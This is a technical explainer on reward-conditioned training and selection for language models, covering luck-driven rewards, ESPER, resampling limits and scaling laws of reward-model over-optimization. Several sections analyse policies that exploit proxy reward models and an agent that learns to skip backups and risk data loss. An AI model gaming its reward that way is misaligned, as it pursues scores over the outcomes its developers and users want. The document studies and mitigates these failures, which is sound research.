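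Training does not enforce this, because the loss covers only the tags in the data. Two models can fit the data equally well and still respond differently to 5.0. One may continue the trend, while the other may treat every score above 2.5 alike or write broken text. Continuing the trend can also be a mistake. At 50 extra words per point, a score of 5.0 would mean a 350-word answer, which may be too long for the question. Hu and colleagues leave data outside the training distribution to future work.

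The risk begins before the examples run out. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive a bound on how far a trained model's reward can fall below that of an ideal tagged model. For a single response with a reward between 0 and 1, it reduces to

$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{\sqrt{2L}}{\alpha}$$

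Here $L$ is the KL divergence between the two models, averaged over all tags in the data, and at least a share $\alpha$ of the responses to every prompt have the requested tag. If $L$ is 0.0002 nats and the tag covers 20 percent of the responses, the shortfall is at most 0.1. If the tag covers 1 percent, the bound is 2, which is more than the whole range of rewards and so guarantees nothing. A rare tag has little influence on the average loss, so the model may fit it much worse than the common ones. For a tag that never occurs, $\alpha$ is zero and there is no bound.

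Developers of language models can easily check for this problem by generating responses under several tags and having people or a separate reward model score them. They can then use the tag with the best results. Quark's rank-based tags don't have this problem.

### Rewards that came from luck

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The gamble gives a reward of 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, so its average reward is 0.6. The training data contain each action equally often.

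| Policy | Safe action | Gamble | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 50% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Model asked for at least 2 | 0% | 100% | 0.6 |
| Model asked for exactly 1 | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |

Only a winning gamble gives a reward of 2 or more, so a model asked for that much always gambles and gets a lower average reward than its training data. More data wouldn't help, because the model correctly learns that the high rewards came from gambling, but gambling is worse on average. The cross-entropy method with a threshold of 2 fails in the same way. It keeps only winning gambles, and further rounds can't correct this because the samples no longer include the safe action.

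This doesn't contradict the improvement guarantee for tags, which assumes that actions with higher expected rewards are at least as likely to earn the tag. Here the safe action has the higher expected reward but never earns the tag.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, prove a general condition for models with unlimited data and capacity. If the data contain an outcome $z$, a model asked for $z$ achieves it reliably only if knowing the outcome doesn't change the probabilities of what the environment does:

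$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, z)$$

where $s_t$ is the situation after $t$ actions. The condition is also sufficient. In the example, a gamble wins 20 percent of the time, but among the attempts that paid at least 2, it won every time. The model therefore learns from a selection of attempts in which gambling has no risk.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give conditions under which a model comes close to the return it is asked for. They consider tasks of $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step:

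- From every starting point, at least a share $\alpha$ of the attempts in the data earns the requested return.
- Each action has a predictable result, except with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$.
- After each step, the developer subtracts the reward already collected from the requested return.

An ideal model's average return then falls short of the request by at most

$$\varepsilon \left( \frac{1}{\alpha} + 2 \right) H^2$$

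If the environment is fully predictable, $\varepsilon$ is zero and so is the shortfall. With five steps, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is already 3 out of a possible 5. The paper shows that the bound can't be improved in general by more than a constant factor.

Asking for 1 instead of 2 solves the problem in the gambling example, but in some tasks no tag works. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, every attempt earns 0 or 1. Suppose the good action succeeds 90 percent of the time but makes up only 10 percent of the data, while the bad action succeeds 10 percent of the time and makes up the rest. Each action then accounts for half the successes, so a model asked for success chooses them equally often and succeeds 50 percent of the time, up from 18 percent in the data. Because the only rewards are 0 and 1, the chance of earning the success tag equals the expected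 reward, so the improvement guarantee applies. A second round of sampling and selection would raise the good action's share to 90 percent.

Luck is not a problem when a language model writes a single response and a fixed reward model scores it. The prompt and the response fully determine the score, so $\varepsilon$ is zero, and the conditions allow the prompt to be random. Sampling tokens at random does no harm either, because a response that scored 3 will score 3 again for the same prompt. But if different people grade the responses, a high grade may only show that the grader was generous.

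Agents that act in changing environments don't have this protection. Suppose an agent can make a backup before it updates a server, for a reward of 0.8, or skip it to save time. In nine cases out of ten, skipping the backup earns a reward of 1, but in the tenth the update fails and the agent loses data, for a reward of −5. The average reward for skipping is 0.4, yet a model asked for a reward of 1 always skips. Selection by rank has a similar weakness, although de Vries and colleagues show that the extra credit it gives to erratic behavior is bounded.

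### Replacing one outcome with an average

Tagging each action with its average return, instead of the return from one attempt, fixes this. The gamble then gets a tag of 0.6 and the safe action a tag of 1.0, so a model asked for 1.0 chooses the safe action. Deciding which attempts to average together is hard when they are long and rarely repeat exactly.

Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, learns these groups. One network assigns each attempt to a group, and another uses the history and the group to predict what the environment will do next. Training changes the groups so that they help predict the agent's actions but not the environment's next step. The groups should then differ in what the agent did, not in how lucky it was. ESPER trains the policy with each group's average return as the tag.

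The researchers compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer, which uses ordinary return tags, and with conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. They used three tasks with random outcomes. The first offered two gambles and a safe action. In the second, a program played Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes failed to block. The third was a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048. The highest possible average return is 1 on every task.

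| Task | Return tags | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are the best results for each method, averaged over three seeds. The paper is inconsistent about return tags on Connect Four, where its text gives a maximum of about 0.2 instead of 0.80. On 2048, increasing the data from 5 percent of the 5 million steps to all of them did not help the model with ordinary tags, but it brought ESPER's results closer to the requested returns. ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and Paster and colleagues warn that its training can be sensitive to settings.

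Tagging by advantage, as Amin and colleagues do for robots, also reduces the effect of luck if the advantage is an average over many attempts. In the gambling example, the average return is 0.8, so the safe action has an advantage of 0.2 and the gamble −0.2. An advantage from a single winning gamble would be 2.2, which is just as misleading as the original return. A critic can average out luck that comes after its prediction, but not luck that has already affected the rewards and situations it uses.

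### Good responses that the data never contain

Conditioning on a tag only reweights the training responses, so a response with zero probability in the data also has zero probability under an ideal tagged model, whatever the tag. A single round of selection has the same limit, because it only keeps responses that were already sampled. A real model can combine parts of different responses into new ones, but its training doesn't reward it for combinations that would score higher.

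Good examples are rare for long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and each step in the data has a 50% chance of being right, only about one attempt in a million gets them all right. Training with a tag for the whole attempt requires examples of complete success, unlike methods that learn the value of each step, which need only examples of good individual steps.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a case in which moderately high returns are misleading even though nothing in the environment is random. One route offers 1 point per step, but the data rarely take the rewarded action there. A worse route offers half a point per step, and the data take the rewarded action half the time. A total of 2 points is about six times as likely to come from the worse route, so a model asked for 2 points is more likely to take that route. In a task of $H$ steps, only a total above $H/2$ indicates the better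 route, and the chance of seeing such a total is at most $10^{-H/2}$. For 20 steps, that is at most one in 10 billion.

Training with return tags can also fail to combine the good parts of separate attempts. Suppose all attempts from one starting point reach a useful intermediate position and then make a mistake, while attempts from another starting point reach the same position and continue correctly. A critic can learn from the second group that the position is valuable, and raise its value estimate for the first starting point. A model trained with return tags has only failed attempts from the first starting point, so it has no example of a high return from there.

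Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested models with return tags on a simulated point that had to move to a goal in the middle of a plane. The data came from a random walk that tended to drift toward one corner. When a ring around the goal carried a penalty, most attempts that reached the goal lost more points in the ring than they gained, and the models never achieved a positive return. When the reward increased gradually toward the goal, the models did well, although the best method that estimated values did better. Value-based methods also outperformed models with return tags on most of the standard robot-control datasets they tried. The exception was a dataset of 25 good human demonstrations, where a Decision Transformer did best.

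### What does resampling add?

Repeated sampling can reach responses that the first dataset missed. If one response in 10,000 is excellent, 1,000 samples have a 10 percent chance of including at least one. If selection and fine-tuning then make each response in the top tenth ten times as likely, one response in 1,000 is excellent, and a new set of 1,000 samples has a 63 percent chance of including at least one. After another round, a set of that size almost always includes one.

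This calculation assumes that the model generalizes. If it only memorized the selected responses, an excellent response missing from the first sample would become less likely. Resampling works when good responses share features with better ones, so that learning the good ones makes the better ones more common.

Progress stops when no sample earns a higher reward than the others. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts and only a correct answer earns a reward, 10,000 samples have about a 1 percent chance of containing a solution. Without one, there is nothing to select, and PPO and GRPO also learn nothing about the solution.

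Selection can also discard a promising approach too early. Suppose that 99 percent of responses use a common approach that scores 6 or 7. The other 1 percent use a rare approach that scores 10 once in 100 tries and 2 otherwise. With 1,000 samples, there is a 90 percent chance that no response scores 10, in which case the elite set contains only the common approach. The model then becomes less likely to try the rare approach again, even though only that approach can score more than 7. The loss of diversity that Xiong and colleagues observed with RAFT++ has a similar effect.

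Developers can make this less likely by sampling more responses, raising the temperature, or keeping some of the old distribution through smoothing or a KL penalty. Rewards for partial progress help when complete success is too rare. If the model still never produces a good response, developers have to add examples from people, from a stronger model or from a search procedure.

### Rewards that the model didn't deserve

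The top tag selects the responses that the reward model rates highly, including those it overrates. Suppose that 5 percent of the responses in a dataset are excellent. The reward model gives the top tag to 80 percent of these, but also to 5 percent of the others, perhaps because they are long and sound confident. The top tag then covers 8.75 percent of the data, and only 46 percent of those responses are excellent. An ideal tagged model reproduces this mixture when prompted with the top tag.

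Further rounds of selection help if the reward model's errors are random and each response gets a fresh score. But if the model always overrates the same kind of response, that kind passes every round and can eventually make up most of the selected responses.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of strong selection in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and called this the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 comparisons between responses, labeled by the gold model. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy, either with PPO or by selecting the best of $n$ responses, and tracked the gold reward.

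The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficients differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-$n$ selection, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is a gold reward of 1.25 at $d = 2.5$. This is a divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to selecting the best of about 1,400 responses. Selecting the best of 60,000, the largest number the researchers tested, would lower the gold reward to 1.16.

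PPO moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-$n$ before its gold reward peaked. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked more alike, and PPO reached a somewhat higher gold reward. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the risk of over-optimization across methods. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance.

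### Random errors and unfamiliar text

Gao and colleagues distinguish several causes of the gap between proxy and gold reward. One is random error. If the proxy score equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, a response with a score of $s$ above the average has an expected gold reward of

$$s \cdot \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

above the average, where $\sigma_g^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$ are the variances of the gold reward and the noise. If the noise has half the variance of the gold reward, a response that scores 3 points above the average is really 2 points above it. Stronger selection is less effective than it appears, but it still helps.

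Something else must cause the decline, and Gao and colleagues expect that it is mainly text unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers beyond the point where length helps. Optimization then moves the policy toward answers that the reward model was never trained to score.

Offline reward tags should suffer less from this second problem, because the reward model scores a fixed set of responses. But requesting a score of 5.0 requires the model to go beyond those responses, and it may exaggerate whatever the reward model overrates. Repeated selection can move the policy much further. In the ideal case, five rounds with an elite fraction of 0.1 move it 11.5 nats, more than the 10 nats of Gao and colleagues' strongest best-of-$n$ test.

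Gao and colleagues name Decision Transformers among the methods they had not tested. They suggest requesting different proxy scores and measuring the gold reward the model achieves at each. This would directly show when a higher tag stops improving the responses.

Over-optimization also occurs in methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward. Gao and colleagues' PPO formula also fit these results well. A correction for answer length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

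### How much selection can the reward model support?

A reward model can be accurate on average and still fail under strong selection. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which best-of-$N$ falls short of the best policy by at least

$$(1 - e^{-3}) \sqrt{\frac{N \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}{32}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ measures the reward model's error. With an error of 0.05, the loss is at least 0.08 for 100 samples and 0.34 for 1,600. The example relies on a bad response with a probability of about $3/N$. A mistake about such a rare response hardly affects the average error, but the response appears among $N$ samples at least 95 percent of the time. This is a worst case, and a typical reward model may do much better.

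The amount of preference data also limits how much selection can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyze a simple model in which the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the reward model learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move at most $K$ nats, the average gain in true reward is at most

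$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the data contain no information about the quality of any others. The best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ above the mean, a bound that grows very slowly with $m$.

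The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the highest gold reward, and a line in $\ln M$ explained 99.0 percent, which is too close to tell which is right. For the larger proxies, the square root fit better. Reweighting the responses by the exponential of their proxy reward gave similar results. In another test, random labeling reversed about a third of the comparisons, and the fit was only slightly worse.

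Both formulas imply that extra data bring diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a factor of 500, raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40 percent.

Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget with the amount of data, roughly as $\ln(pM)$. A smaller budget gives up possible gains, and a larger one risks over-optimization. Since a threshold tag for the top fraction $\rho$ uses $\ln(1/\rho)$ nats, the tag should be no more selective than the top $1/(pM)$ of responses under this rule. With $M = 100{,}000$ comparisons and a hypothetical $p$ of 0.001, that limit would be the top 1 percent. However, $p$ is unknown in practice, and the experiments selected or reweighted existing responses without training a policy, so developers would still have to check the result with human ratings.

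Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate from their PPO formula that splitting training into $k$ stages, each with a new reward model, would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold reward. With $\beta = 0.2$, $d = 3$ and four stages, the gain would be 0.83. They did not test this, and the estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same across stages and that the distances add up. Because the estimate leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, new reward models would not recover the reward that selection loses to random error.
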